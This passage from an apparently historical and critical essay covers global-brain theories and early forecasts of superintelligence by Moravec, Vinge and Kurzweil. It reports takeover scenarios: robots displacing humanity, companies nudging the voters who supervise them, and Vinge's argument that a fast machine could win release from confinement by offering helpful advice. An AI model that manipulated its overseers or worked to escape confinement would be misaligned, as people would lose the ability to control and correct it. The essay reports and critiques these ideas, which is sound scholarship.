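Evolution has joined separate organisms into larger ones several times, so Turchin's step is possible in principle. Biologists who study these transitions consider them rare and difficult, because a cooperative group attracts free riders, who take the benefits and contribute nothing.

To see why, suppose each of ten people can pay 1 unit into a common project, and every unit paid in produces 3 units, which all ten share equally whether they paid or not. If everyone pays, each person receives 3 units and is 2 better off. If one person refuses, the other nine produce 27 units and everyone receives 2.7, so the refuser is 2.7 better off and the others only 1.7. Each person who pays 1 unit gets back just 0.3 of it, so each does better by refusing whatever the others do, but if they all refuse, nobody gets anything.

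The cells of an animal largely avoid this problem because they carry the same genes, so a cell that helps the body reproduce helps pass on its own genes. Worker ants are close relatives and mostly leave breeding to the queen. Humans compete to have children and get rich. Heylighen calls them "genetically ambivalent" towards society and thinks they have less in common with ants than with sponges or slime moulds, whose cells can survive alone as well as together. In 1995 he and the social scientist Donald T. Campbell examined the problem in detail and concluded, according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism*, that humanity was not yet a superorganism and that serious obstacles stood in the way.

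They also suggested a way past the obstacles, and Heylighen summarises their argument. Where people communicate closely or imitate each other, the majority tends to impose its views on the minority. A free rider is usually a minority of one, so they come under strong pressure to conform, and the whole group ends up following the same rules. Groups whose rules favour cooperation then outcompete the others. As communication spreads across the world, the cooperating groups grow larger.

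The Australian evolutionist John Stewart gave a more general answer in 2000. He argued that anyone who gains control of a group, even for selfish reasons, will eventually learn to manage it well. A warlord may seize a community to plunder it, but rivals will push him aside if it is weak, so he benefits from defending it, settling its quarrels and punishing its cheats. Police, courts and governments could develop this way without anyone being unselfish.

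Both answers give a reasonable account of how cooperation has grown so far, but both depend on competition between groups. Conformity preserves whatever the majority already does, including dodging the common work, and only rivalry with better-run groups removes bad rules. Stewart's warlord behaves well because he has rivals. A superorganism that covered the whole planet would have none, so the pressure that made groups cooperative would disappear when the last two merged. Heylighen, in his FAQ for Principia Cybernetica Web, thinks it very unlikely that the global brain would ever split into competing ones. A warlord who ruled the world would still profit from a productive population, but there would be much less to stop him from keeping the profit.

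The appeal to conformity is also in some tension with Heylighen's view that the network owes its intelligence to the variety of its members. He writes in the FAQ that even ants would starve if they never left the trails of other ants, because the food at the end would run out. The pressure to conform that he describes acts on beliefs and ideas as well as on morals, which doesn't fit the possible reply that people should conform about the rules of cooperation and differ about everything else.

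Heylighen has a better answer for the special case of knowledge, which people can share without losing it, as when someone passes on a recipe. If a network can collect knowledge from what people do anyway, contributing takes no extra effort and they gain nothing by holding back. That solves the problem of the free rider who reads and never writes. It doesn't help with fisheries or carbon emissions, where what one person takes is lost to everyone else. But it explains why Heylighen expected integration to come through the Web, and why he wanted the Web to learn from its users without requiring extra work from them.

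### A Web that learns from its users

Turchin and Joslyn founded the Principia Cybernetica Project in 1989 to develop a philosophy jointly over the Internet, and Heylighen joined a year later. The Web soon gave them something to experiment on. Turchin had already worried in 1977 that science was producing more than anyone could keep track of. He cited the coal industry, where 85 percent of applications for invention certificates for one type of machine were rejected in 1961 because they repeated earlier work. He proposed completely formalizing the language of science so that machines could process it. Tim Berners-Lee, who created the Web, later proposed a somewhat similar "semantic web", but Heylighen notes that it proved hard to find strict categories all users could agree on.

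Heylighen and his doctoral student Johan Bollen tried to do without categories. Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, let the behaviour of the users decide which pages belonged together. They borrowed the idea from Hebb's rule, which says that the connection between two neurons gets stronger when both are active within a short time. Every link in their network has a strength, and three rules change it:

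- **Frequency:** when a user goes from A to B, the link from A to B gains 1.
- **Transitivity:** when a user goes from A to B and then to C, the link from A to C gains 0.5.
- **Symmetry:** when a user goes from A to B, the link from B back to A gains 0.3.

In an invented example, four pages are called Bread, Flour, Mill and River, and each page shows only its two strongest links. Bread's links begin with small random strengths of 0.4 for Flour, 0.3 for River and 0.1 for Mill, so its visitors see Flour and River. One visitor goes from Bread to Flour, then to Mill. The next goes from Bread to Mill, then to River.

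| Link from Bread to | At the start | After Bread → Flour → Mill | After Bread → Mill → River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flour | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| River | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Mill | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Bread did not show a link to Mill, so the first visitor could not click on one. But transitivity raised that link's strength to 0.6, enough to replace River on the page. The second visitor could then go directly from Bread to Mill, which made that link the strongest of all. Repeating this process can gradually shorten a long path to a single link. Symmetry also gave Flour a link back to Bread, with a strength of 0.3. Some shortcuts will be useless. For example, a path from Cat to Mouse to Cheese also strengthens the link from Cat to Cheese. Link strengths never decrease, but other links overtake one that nobody chooses, and the page stops showing it.

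To test the rules, Bollen and Heylighen built a network of the 150 most frequent English nouns, with random links between them. Each page showed a word and its ten strongest links, and visitors picked the word they associated most closely with it. They ran two experiments three months apart, each with over 600 Internet volunteers who made an average of about ten choices. There were 22,500 possible links, but most words belonged to sensible groups after only 2,500 choices. At first, the list under "mind" was headed by table, order, figure and party, but after 4,200 choices across the network it was headed by thought, idea, knowledge, view and education.

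At the end of the second experiment, a mathematical analysis of the links found nine clusters, including one for time (age, century, day, evening) and one for control (authority, power, influence). At least 6 of the 20 strongest links first gained strength through transitivity or symmetry, before visitors chose them directly. The clusters in the two experiments overlapped by 76 percent, although the networks had started from different random links. Bollen and Heylighen rightly say that two runs are not enough to prove the result stable.

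The experiments also had a defect, which the researchers called the attractor effect. Words with many incoming links drew more visitors and so gained still more links, until nearly every path in the first experiment ended in the same cluster. Words outside it got few visitors, so their links changed little. For the second experiment, the researchers added the symmetry rule, which reduced the problem by creating paths back out of the cluster.

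Bollen and Heylighen considered the objection that a learning Web would favour conventional opinion. They replied that the rules do not change an author's own links, and that readers of a specialised page would mostly strengthen links to other specialised pages. Both points are fair, but in their first experiment the popular words left the others with few visitors, though nobody intended this.

The experiments showed that simple rules can pool many people's associations without a central editor, which is a narrower result than turning the Web into a brain. The volunteers were told to choose the strongest association, so every click was an answer to the same question, but people on the open Web click for many reasons. Bollen and Heylighen suggested withholding the bonus when a user went straight back to the previous page. This would filter out some bad links, but it would not stop a page's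 owner from following the same path repeatedly.

In the same paper, they also expect a brain to do more than remember. They note that neural networks guide behaviour towards goals and correct their knowledge when the behaviour has the wrong effects. The Web did neither, and their rules only partly make up for this, because the rules strengthen a link when people use it, whether or not the page it leads to is true.

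### Answering questions and making decisions

Heylighen wanted the Web to think as well as learn, and in *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain* he proposes spreading activation as the mechanism. His example is a dog that keeps licking mirrors. If nobody has written about mirror-licking dogs, a keyword search finds nothing useful. In a network with learned links, though, "dog" is strongly linked to "animal", "mirror" to "glass" and "licking" to "touching". The search activates the original words, the activation spreads along these links, and a document on animals that like to touch glass receives activation from all three. The user can look at the result, rephrase the problem and search again.

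Heylighen and Bollen tried this on their 150 nouns with a game of guessing a word from clues. Given "control" and "society", the network produced "government". Heylighen reports that it played about as well as a person within its small vocabulary, but he gives no scores. The mechanism works well for finding what people have already written down, which is enough for many questions, but it cannot detect when an answer is wrong.

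Applying the rules to the whole Web raised practical problems. A server could see which page a visitor had just come from, but the transitivity rule also required the page before that, and servers worldwide would have had to agree on a way to exchange the information. In the FAQ for Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen mentions an easier method, a huge central database fed with the browsing habits of millions of users. He considered it only a short-term solution because it fitted poorly with the idea of a distributed brain. The database would have put the global brain's memory under one organisation's control, even though he defines the global brain as something that no organisation controls.

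*The Global Brain as a New Utopia* (Heylighen, 2002) describes how such a network might make decisions. The Brussels transport company had put a route planner on the Web in 2001, and Heylighen imagined a system that tracked travellers by satellite, collected their fares automatically and sent vans to wherever people were waiting. Fares would rise on the more polluting routes as sensors measured dirtier air. Governments would choose which kinds of transport to tax or subsidise, and the system would do the calculations. Such a system is plausible and would be useful, but it seems odd to call it a brain when governments would set its priorities.

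In his article on the Web and the global brain, Heylighen acknowledged that even a "super-brain" made of people and computers would not amount to a metasystem transition beyond human thought, because Turchin's definition requires something that steers the thoughts of the level below. He called what was missing "metarationality", the ability to create new concepts, rules and models automatically. Programs that search data for general patterns were a beginning. They might discover, for instance, that most mirror-licking dogs have the same nervous disease, even though no vet had said so. But he admitted that the techniques had not yet been integrated, and he could only suggest where a unified model might start.

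### Wikipedia and stigmergy

People can also build something together without a plan or software that learns. Heylighen explains this with stigmergy, in which one person's work leaves a trace in a shared medium that prompts someone else to continue. For example, a reader of Wikipedia, which Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger started in 2001, might write three sentences about a village church and get the date wrong. A local historian might then correct the date, and a tourist who sees that there is no picture might add one. Each can see from the article what is left to do, so they don't need to know each other or be online at the same time. Their additions also give later readers more to improve.

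By 2010 the English Wikipedia had more than three million articles. It is the strongest evidence for the theory, because millions of people actually built it. It also fits Heylighen's answer to the free-rider problem, since someone who reads articles without writing any takes nothing from anyone else.

Vandals, however, do damage that others have to repair, and Wikipedia relies on written rules, discussion pages and administrators who can block people. Stigmergy coordinates much of the work, but the project also needs the sort of control mechanism that biologists say every cooperative group needs.

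### Goertzel's two phases

In 1996 Heylighen and the American mathematician Ben Goertzel founded the Global Brain Group. Turchin, de Rosnay, Stock, Russell and Mayer-Kress joined. Most discussion took place on a mailing list with restricted membership. The group held its first workshop in July 2001. Principia Cybernetica Web describes it as an "authoritative" body that could make its voice heard when important decisions came up, but it is unclear whether anyone outside the group wanted its advice.

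The founders meant different things by a global brain. In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, Goertzel predicted that the Web would grow within a couple of decades into a "largely autonomous" mind. In the first phase, this mind is separate from people, who interact with it through computer terminals and virtual-reality headsets. In the second phase, most or perhaps all people become part of it, making it a collective entity that is part human and part digital. Goertzel remarked that people would be incorporating themselves into an "alien" intelligence of their own creation and partly merging with each other.

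His argument for the first phase began with computing power. He thought the best computers of 1996 were far less powerful than a chicken's brain. Somebody could wire 100,000 of the best chips together, but this might take three years, and if chips doubled in speed every eighteen months, the finished machine would be only as powerful as 25,000 of the chips on sale by then. The Web avoided this problem because its users kept buying new computers. Once pages could contain small programs, each page could act as something like a neuron, or a cluster of neurons, and each link as a synapse.

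Goertzel saw that power was not enough. He wrote that connecting intelligent programs at random would no more produce a mind than connecting pieces of brain tissue at random would produce a working cortex. He based the right organisation on his own theory, the "psynet model", in which a mind consists of abstract patterns and can therefore exist in any suitable material. He conceded that nobody had demonstrated the model in a specific and definitive way, but still called it a "striking and definite" conclusion that the global Web mind was coming soon and achievable with current technology. An untested theory is weak support for such a confident claim, and the second phase, in which people eventually join the Web mind, has even less support because he gives no clear mechanism for combining their minds with it.

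### The place of individual people

In Turchin's theory, an individual is to the super-being roughly what a cell is to an animal. Turchin did not think this had to make people less free. He argued that cells in a body still exchange matter and divide, and that the animal's life arises through these functions. A person's corresponding function is the creative act of free will, so a healthy super-being would have to preserve it. He regarded totalitarian states, which suppress it, as a failed form of integration. But the comparison can also be used to argue against freedom, because a body strictly controls when its cells divide, and cells that escape this control can form tumours.

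Heylighen gave people a more practical role. He expected an intelligent Web to look for gaps and contradictions in its knowledge, identify the person most likely to understand each problem, and send that person a question. Users' brains would become nodes that other users, or the Web itself, could consult. People could refuse to answer, but Heylighen also imagined a rule requiring anyone who used the network to provide some knowledge in return. This would effectively prevent free riding, but it would be hard on anyone who depended on the network and had little knowledge to offer.

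"The Human Macro-organism as Fungus", a 1996 parody in *Wired* by David Williams, joked about how much people already depended on each other. The bibliography on Principia Cybernetica Web calls the parody intelligent and says Williams pointed out that Bill Gates would be dead within four days if someone left him on the veldt. Heylighen's slime-mould comparison seems a bit generous by this standard, because although some people can live outside society, most people in rich countries would not last long.

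In the FAQ for Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen promises that control "will always remain in human hands". He means collective control, and he compares the global brain with a market, which responds to what all its customers want. One person would have about as much control over such a system as one shopper has over the price of wheat. Even people as a group would matter less if Heylighen's "metarationality" ever worked, because a network that could form its own concepts and test its own theories would need to query people less often.

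## Robots as heirs and the singularity, 1988 to 2005

Heylighen promised people a lasting place in his network, since its intelligence came from them. Hans Moravec, who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines that could manage without people. The young transhumanist movement took most of its expectations about superintelligence from Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988), a 1993 paper by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, and the forecasts of the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

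### Mind children

Moravec's case for calling robots our children begins with inheritance. People pass on both genes and a growing stock of knowledge, kept in their heads, libraries and computers. So far, this culture has needed people to maintain it. In passages of *Mind Children* reproduced on the website organism.earth, Moravec argues that machines do more of this work every year and will eventually maintain, copy and improve themselves. He writes that our DNA "will find itself out of a job" when culture carries on without human bodies.

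Moravec explains how human knowledge might outlast human beings, but that is not quite the same as humans having heirs. A robot that stored every play ever written would carry on human culture in his sense, even if it never had any reason to look at one.

In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of his second book, *Robot* (1999), Moravec says that robots could "rather quickly" displace us from existence. He is not very alarmed, because he regards them as "ourselves in more potent form", and he thinks we should give them every advantage and bow out when we can no longer contribute. Bill Joy's 2000 *Wired* article was partly a reply to this calm. Moravec's comparison of robots to children is weaker than he makes it sound. Children take over because their parents grow old and die, and few families would expect healthy parents to bow out early because their children were cleverer.

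Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, gives a timetable for the takeover, with computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second:

| Generation of robot | Years | Computing power | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS | Finds its way around and handles objects |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS | Learns from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 MIPS | Simulates an action before trying it |
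| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 MIPS | Reasons and understands language |

If a kitchen worktop is too cramped for the job, a first-generation robot gets stuck and its owner has to find new software. A second-generation robot fumbles until it finds a way. A third-generation robot rehearses the task in simulation and probably succeeds the first time. An owner could tell a fourth-generation robot to "earn a living" and leave the details to it.

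Moravec expected robots to take over farming and manufacturing while people earned money by serving and amusing each other, but he saw that this would not last. At present, the money a factory worker pays a barber returns to the worker when the barber buys food and manufactured goods. Robots do not buy haircuts, so once they have replaced the factory worker, the barber's money flows into industry and stays there, until warehouses are full of goods that nobody can afford. Only the owners of industry still receive an income from it.

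He thought the majority would vote to change this. Governments would tax the robot companies and pay the money out as pensions, lowering the retirement age step by step "towards birth". He liked the word "pension" because he was describing the retirement of the whole "original-model human race". As examples of how people might live, he pointed to the oil-rich Gulf states and Switzerland, where he thought comfort had made most citizens content but had not stopped some from excelling.

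Voters would control the robots, which would have no vote. Each company's software would contain a large body of law, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, that made it want to obey. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, which Elon University excerpts in its archive of predictions, Moravec admitted that a malfunction might still produce a "rogue corporation". He proposed that the law-abiding companies suppress it together.

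Two of his own predictions undermine this arrangement. He expects companies to leave any community that taxes them too heavily, which would limit the pensions voters could set for themselves. He also expects companies competing for customers to understand human psychology so well that they steer people with subtle nudges, "like adults redirecting toddlers", which would let the companies influence the same people who are meant to supervise them.

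Moravec would also have allowed people to become far more than human if they gave up their legal standing and left Earth with a severance payment. In space they would join companies that had outlived their owners on Earth, and the people and companies would rebuild themselves as they liked. More advanced neighbours might eat anyone who left too late for their materials and useful thoughts. People who stayed on Earth would be safer, but not permanently. The synopsis of *Robot* says that "tame" superintelligences could support us "for a while", but that the future belongs to the "wild" ones.

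### From the retina to the brain

To estimate when machines could match people, Moravec compared a piece of the nervous system with programs that do a similar job. He chose the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that picks out edges and movement before sending signals to the brain. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an adaptation of *Mind Children*, works through the estimate:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports on its patch of the image about ten times a second. That makes 10 million results per second.
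2. A computer vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such result, so matching the retina takes 1 billion instructions per second.
3. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose 10,000 as a compromise.
4. Matching the brain therefore takes 1 billion × 10,000, or 10 trillion instructions per second.

This was about a million times the power of a desk computer. The cost of computing had been falling by a factor of 1,000 every twenty years, and a factor of a million is two such falls. Moravec therefore expected a personal computer to reach the power of a brain in forty years, or by the late 2020s. (The fourth-generation robot in his timetable has only about a third of this power.)

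The third step is the shakiest. Scaling by the number of neurons would have given 1 trillion, and scaling by volume 100 trillion. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) switched to volume, which raised his estimate tenfold. At the old rate of improvement, a tenfold error shifts the forecast date by less than seven years, and a thousandfold error by only twenty. Even large errors change the date little when a forecast rests on an exponential trend, provided that the trend continues and that computing power is what was missing.

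Moravec checked the new figure against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did the work of a general computer running at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, and concluded that the figures agreed. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible if his estimate for the brain had been ten times higher.

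The estimate also depends on the kind of program the computer runs. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, divides 100 trillion instructions per second by the brain's 100 billion neurons and gets 1,000 instructions per second for each. He admits that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but he was assuming very efficient programs that reproduce the combined function of a group of a thousand neurons. Writing such a program requires knowing what the group does. Vision researchers knew this fairly well for the retina, but nobody knew it for most of the brain.

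Moravec thought that the software would come as the hardware improved. John McCarthy, the AI pioneer who supervised him at Stanford, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that only the right ideas were missing. In reply, Moravec pointed to cases such as reading print. In the late 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, programs could read most typefaces using rules that people had written. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) adds that AI researchers had been stuck with machines of about 1 MIPS for decades before 1990, which would explain why the field had made so little progress.

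The economist Robin Hanson pressed Moravec on this in an online discussion (Hanson and Moravec 1998). If progress depends on the power of the typical researcher's computer, Hanson asked, why not fire most of the researchers and give supercomputers to the rest? Programs for reading print improved as computers got faster, but researchers were also developing and testing ideas during those years, and Moravec's examples do not show how much each contributed.

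He kept pushing back his target date. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalls that in 1978 he thought a crash programme might achieve humanlike performance in as little as ten years. In 1988 he expected it in forty years, on a computer costing $10,000. In 1998 he still expected it in forty years, but on a computer costing only $1,000. He also conceded that the household robots he had hoped for had not arrived.

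### Moving a mind into a machine

Moravec did not want to spend a very long life listening to superintelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. Genetic engineering would not help enough, he thought, because neurons switch less than a thousand times a second. His solution in *After Life* was uploading, by an operation that the patient stays awake for:

1. A robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the brain.
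2. The instruments map the first few millimetres of tissue and record its signals, and the surgeon writes a program that models this layer.
3. The program runs on a computer next to the patient and receives the same inputs as the tissue. The surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match almost perfectly.
4. The patient presses a button, and electrodes feed the program's output to the rest of the brain in place of the tissue's own. The patient should notice no difference.
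5. When the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer of tissue and starts on the next one.
6. Eventually the skull is empty. The surgeon lifts out the hand, the old body dies, and the patient wakes up in a new one.

This operation needs much more computing power than the hardware estimate, which covers any efficient program with human abilities. An upload has to reproduce one particular person's brain closely enough to keep their memories and character.

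In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec addressed the obvious objection that a copy of a person is not the same person. If a machine scanned a patient's whole brain at once and built a new person, the copy might believe that it was the patient, but the patient would still be lying on the table. If the scan destroyed the brain, the patient would be dead even though the copy lived on.

He replied that the objection assumes "body identity", the view that a person is the material of their body. He preferred "pattern identity", the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in that material. He compared this to a sentence printed in thousands of books, which is still one sentence and survives until the last copy is gone. On his view, if a machine makes two copies of you, both are you at first, but they become different people as their experiences diverge. He argued that destroying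 one immediately loses nothing, but destroying it after a year would be murder.

Pattern identity has some support from ordinary life, because our bodies replace much of their material over the years and we remain the same people. This supports the gradual operation better than the instant copy, since only the copy creates a second person. Moravec thought the two procedures were equally good. Suppose the scan is harmless and, ten seconds later, the surgeon offers to dispose of the original. By Moravec's reasoning, only ten seconds of a life would be lost. The person on the table could reasonably refuse, because they will not experience anything the copy does. Which copy survives can therefore matter to a person in a way that it cannot matter to a printed sentence. Moravec called the fear of dying this way a leftover from our evolutionary past, which may explain why we have it but does not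 show that it is mistaken.

The physicist Roger Penrose raised a different objection when he reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in 1990. He argued that a patient might not notice losing one small part of the brain, and that as more of it was lost, less of the patient would be left to notice anything. Awareness could fade during the operation while the computer kept running. The button would not detect this, because if the program sends the right signals, the patient will report that everything feels normal whether or not it does.

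Penrose distinguished three views about computers and consciousness. The first, which Moravec took for granted, is that the right computation is enough for a conscious mind. The second, which Penrose associated with the philosopher John Searle, is that a computer could simulate everything a brain does without being conscious. The third, Penrose's own, is that some of what the brain does cannot be computed, so no ordinary computer could simulate it properly.

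His objection to uploading is strongest if the second view is true. If the third is true, the simulation would give wrong outputs, and the surgeon would presumably see the errors on the display and stop. The second view is also bleaker, since machines could then outperform people and take over from them while experiencing nothing. Penrose concluded from the third view that computers would never achieve genuine understanding or intelligence, which is a prediction about their abilities.

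If uploading did work, Moravec did not expect individuals to stay separate for long. Uploads could exchange memories, and because other people's skills would often be better than one's own, he thought everyone would end up remembering mostly other people's experiences. He ends *After Life* by suggesting that the whole universe might become "an extended thinking entity". This resembles Turchin's merged mind, though Moravec reaches it through robotics, and it is just as unclear who has survived. Filiss's hostile essay *Uploading* quotes Moravec's 1993 admission that such a mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

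### The Extropians and the World Transhumanist Association

That admission appeared in *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More had started in California in 1988 with Tom Bell, a lawyer who called himself T. O. Morrow. They coined the name to mean the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. More's Extropians wanted to overcome death and every other biological limit, and most of them distrusted government. The magazine was one of the main places where people argued about uploading. It published articles by David Ross on persons and programs in 1992 and by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle on uploading consciousness in 1993. In 1994 Hanson wrote there about how the economy would change if uploads came before other forms of AI.

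Max More edited the proceedings of the Extropy Institute's first conference, held in 1994, which included Moravec's *The Age of Robots*. The paper must have made some of the audience uncomfortable, because the future it describes depends on taxing companies to pay everyone a pension.

Nick Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, later renamed Humanity+, in 1998 as a broader and more academic organisation. That March, in *Announcement* (1998), Bostrom told a transhumanist mailing list about the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*, which contained Moravec's paper on computer hardware and the brain. Machine superintelligence was therefore part of organised transhumanism from the beginning, alongside longer life and better health. This did not commit the movement to Moravec's conclusion that people should give way to machines, which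 Humanity+ rejected.

### Vinge's four routes

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, predicted the technical means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of "the human era" shortly afterwards. He said that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He gave four ways in which it could come about:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
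- Large computer networks, together with "their associated users", wake up as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- Links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge called the result the Singularity, a word that von Neumann had reportedly used in the 1950s for a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Von Neumann seems to have meant rapid technical progress in general, whereas Vinge meant the arrival of something smarter than people, which would greatly speed up further progress, as in Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge thought we could no more foresee what came next than a dog can follow human affairs.

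The second route connects the global brain to superintelligence. Turchin and Heylighen had described a network that grows more intelligent as people use it, while Good had described a machine that designs better machines. In Vinge's paper, either could lead to the Singularity. A reader who doubted that anyone could program a mind might still expect the Singularity, because the Internet might produce it. Vinge thought the Internet was developing fastest of the human-machine projects he listed and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else".

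He argued that improving people and their tools should be easier than pure AI, since humans have already solved the hardest problems of development. He recommended research on chess teams of people and computers, software for group work, and portable interfaces. He believed a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

Vinge's evidence for the network route was Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. He thought the computer systems of the time would collapse under their own complexity without the advice that administrators gave each other there. But Usenet consisted of people answering questions, and Vinge doesn't explain how such a thing would wake up. Runaway progress is also harder to explain on this route. A fast machine might redesign itself overnight, but a network that depends on its users would have to wait for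 them to read each proposed change. As the network came to need people less, this route would become more like the first.

Vinge did not think anyone could prevent the Singularity. He argued that each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it would only let someone else get there first. He also doubted that confinement would work. A machine that thinks a million times faster than its guards could do a year of thinking in about half a minute of their time, and over several such years it could probably come up with helpful advice that would let it out.

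He warned that the human race might become physically extinct and that this might not be the worst possibility. Machines might keep minds of roughly human ability as components, perhaps only to process signals. He had hoped the human-machine routes would be safer but could not show that they were. Enhancing individuals could create a "rather sinister elite", and a person with superhuman powers would still have instincts from a violent evolutionary past. He added that an Internet that woke up along with all mankind could also look like a nightmare.

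Vinge described what would count against his prediction. At a workshop in 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's view that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years, but a minority thought that single neurons might do far more computing than generally believed. Existing machines could then be 10 billion times less powerful than the brain. In that case, he thought, chips might become too complicated for people to design, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s, and no machine would ever wake up.

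### Kurzweil's curve

Ray Kurzweil, who had developed machines that read print aloud, argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that evolution, including the evolution of technology, speeds up because it uses the products of each stage to create the next. Any one technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off, at which point another replaces it. By his count, computing had already moved through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to come next. Computer speed for a given price had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and was doubling every year by its end.

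Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 20 million billion calculations per second. This is 200 times Moravec's 1998 figure, but if computing power doubles every year, it grows that much in less than eight years. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy as much computing power as one human brain around 2023, and as much as all human brains combined around 2049.

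According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his forecasts, he has repeatedly said that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029. He expects that by 2045 we will multiply our intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI, which he calls the Singularity. Unlike Vinge, he thinks we can say a good deal about life afterwards.

Kurzweil supports the trend with a small mathematical model. He assumes that computing power is proportional to our knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, or exponentially. The second assumption already contains this conclusion. If discoveries get harder, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to only the square root of computing power, the same model gives growth with the square of time, which is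 far slower than exponential growth. Past computer prices do support the exponential version, but the model gives no independent reason to think it will continue.

His broader claim is harder to assess. He says that the twenty-first century will produce roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the 2001 rate, because the rate doubles every decade. That figure assumes that each decade runs from the start at the rate it reaches only at its end, while a smooth doubling gives about 15,000. The bigger problem is that, although a computer's speed can double, it is unclear what it would mean for medicine, farming and law to make twice as much progress as before.

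Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil all expected human-level machines within a few decades. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because Vinge took his hardware trend from Moravec's *Mind Children* and Kurzweil plotted much the same history of the falling price of computing.

### From faster computers to general intelligence

Kurzweil accepted that enough computing power is "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence, which also needs the right software. He preferred to get that software by scanning and copying the brain. He thought the most practical way to scan it would be to send billions of robots the size of blood cells through its capillaries, but he expected that technology only by 2030, about the same time as the AI he predicted for 2029. He also suggested training programs to read and then having them read all the world's books, magazines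 and scientific journals, which is roughly how companies later built large language models.

Even with a good learning method, developing the software takes computing power that the hardware estimates leave out. Suppose a machine has the power of a brain and learns at a person's pace, so that a twenty-year upbringing takes twenty years. Testing a thousand versions within one year would then require the computing power of 20,000 such machines. If computing power for a given price doubles every year, researchers would have to wait about fourteen years to buy that much for the price of the first machine. The delay might be much shorter if they spent more money or found a method that learns faster than a child. Even so, knowing when a computer will match a brain is not enough to predict when anyone will have a useful program to run on it.

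The history of AI after 2005 nevertheless supports Moravec over McCarthy on their main disagreement. The most capable systems learned from huge amounts of data, using computing power that nobody had in the 1970s. Researchers still had to devise the learning methods, but the hardware let them find out which ones worked.

Kurzweil's argument about what follows human-level AI is stronger. His company took years to train one computer to recognise continuous speech, but a customer could load the result in seconds. A person who has learned French cannot pass it on that quickly. So a machine that matched people at everything would already be ahead of them, because it could also copy its skills to other machines.

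### Who would merge and who would be replaced

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, answered the title question of his 1994 article *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* with "Yes, but they will be our children." He borrowed the phrase "mind-children" from Moravec and saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". But the future he described was closer to a transformation of humans than Moravec's. People would replace worn-out organs, then add new parts to their brains, and finally replace the brains entirely.

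Minsky thought this was feasible because a copy of a brain would not need every detail. Each part works despite small variations in the parts it depends on, so reproducing what each part does to the others should be enough. He also doubted that a person knows very much. The psychologist Thomas Landauer had reviewed many memory experiments, in which people retained about 2 bits of information per second at best. At that rate, twelve hours of learning a day for a hundred years would total about 3 billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. The estimate is based on what people can recall in tests, however, and Minsky could only suppose that skills such as skiing have similar limits.

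When Minsky tried these ideas on several audiences, at least three quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were already long enough. He found this worrying. Their response is also a practical problem for his answer, because robots would be the children, in his sense, only of people who agreed to become them.

Kurzweil also expected merging, and he insisted that civilisation would "remain human" even when most of its intelligence was no longer biological. Whether it would depends partly on what one calls human, as Bernal had noticed when he wrote about "the humanity that counts". Kurzweil thought that superhuman intelligences would seem like servants to people who stayed as they were, and would satisfy those people's needs using only a trivial part of their powers. He said less about what would happen if the intelligences lost interest in doing this.

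Moravec thought individuals could join the machines by uploading or by leaving Earth, but he expected humanity as a whole to retire and then fade away. Vinge hoped people would become their own successors but doubted that even this would preserve them. He thought a mind that never grew would begin to repeat itself after a few thousand years, like a loop of tape, while one that kept growing might eventually feel very little in common with the person it had once been.

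## Objections about freedom, survival and human nature, 1998 to 2010

Moravec and Vinge had written mainly for readers who found superhuman machines exciting. Around 2000, their forecasts and Heylighen's plans for a global brain reached a wider public, and many new readers were alarmed. Some feared for people's freedom and some for the survival of the species. Others accepted that people might live on as posthumans but thought they would lose something important.

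### A hive or a police state

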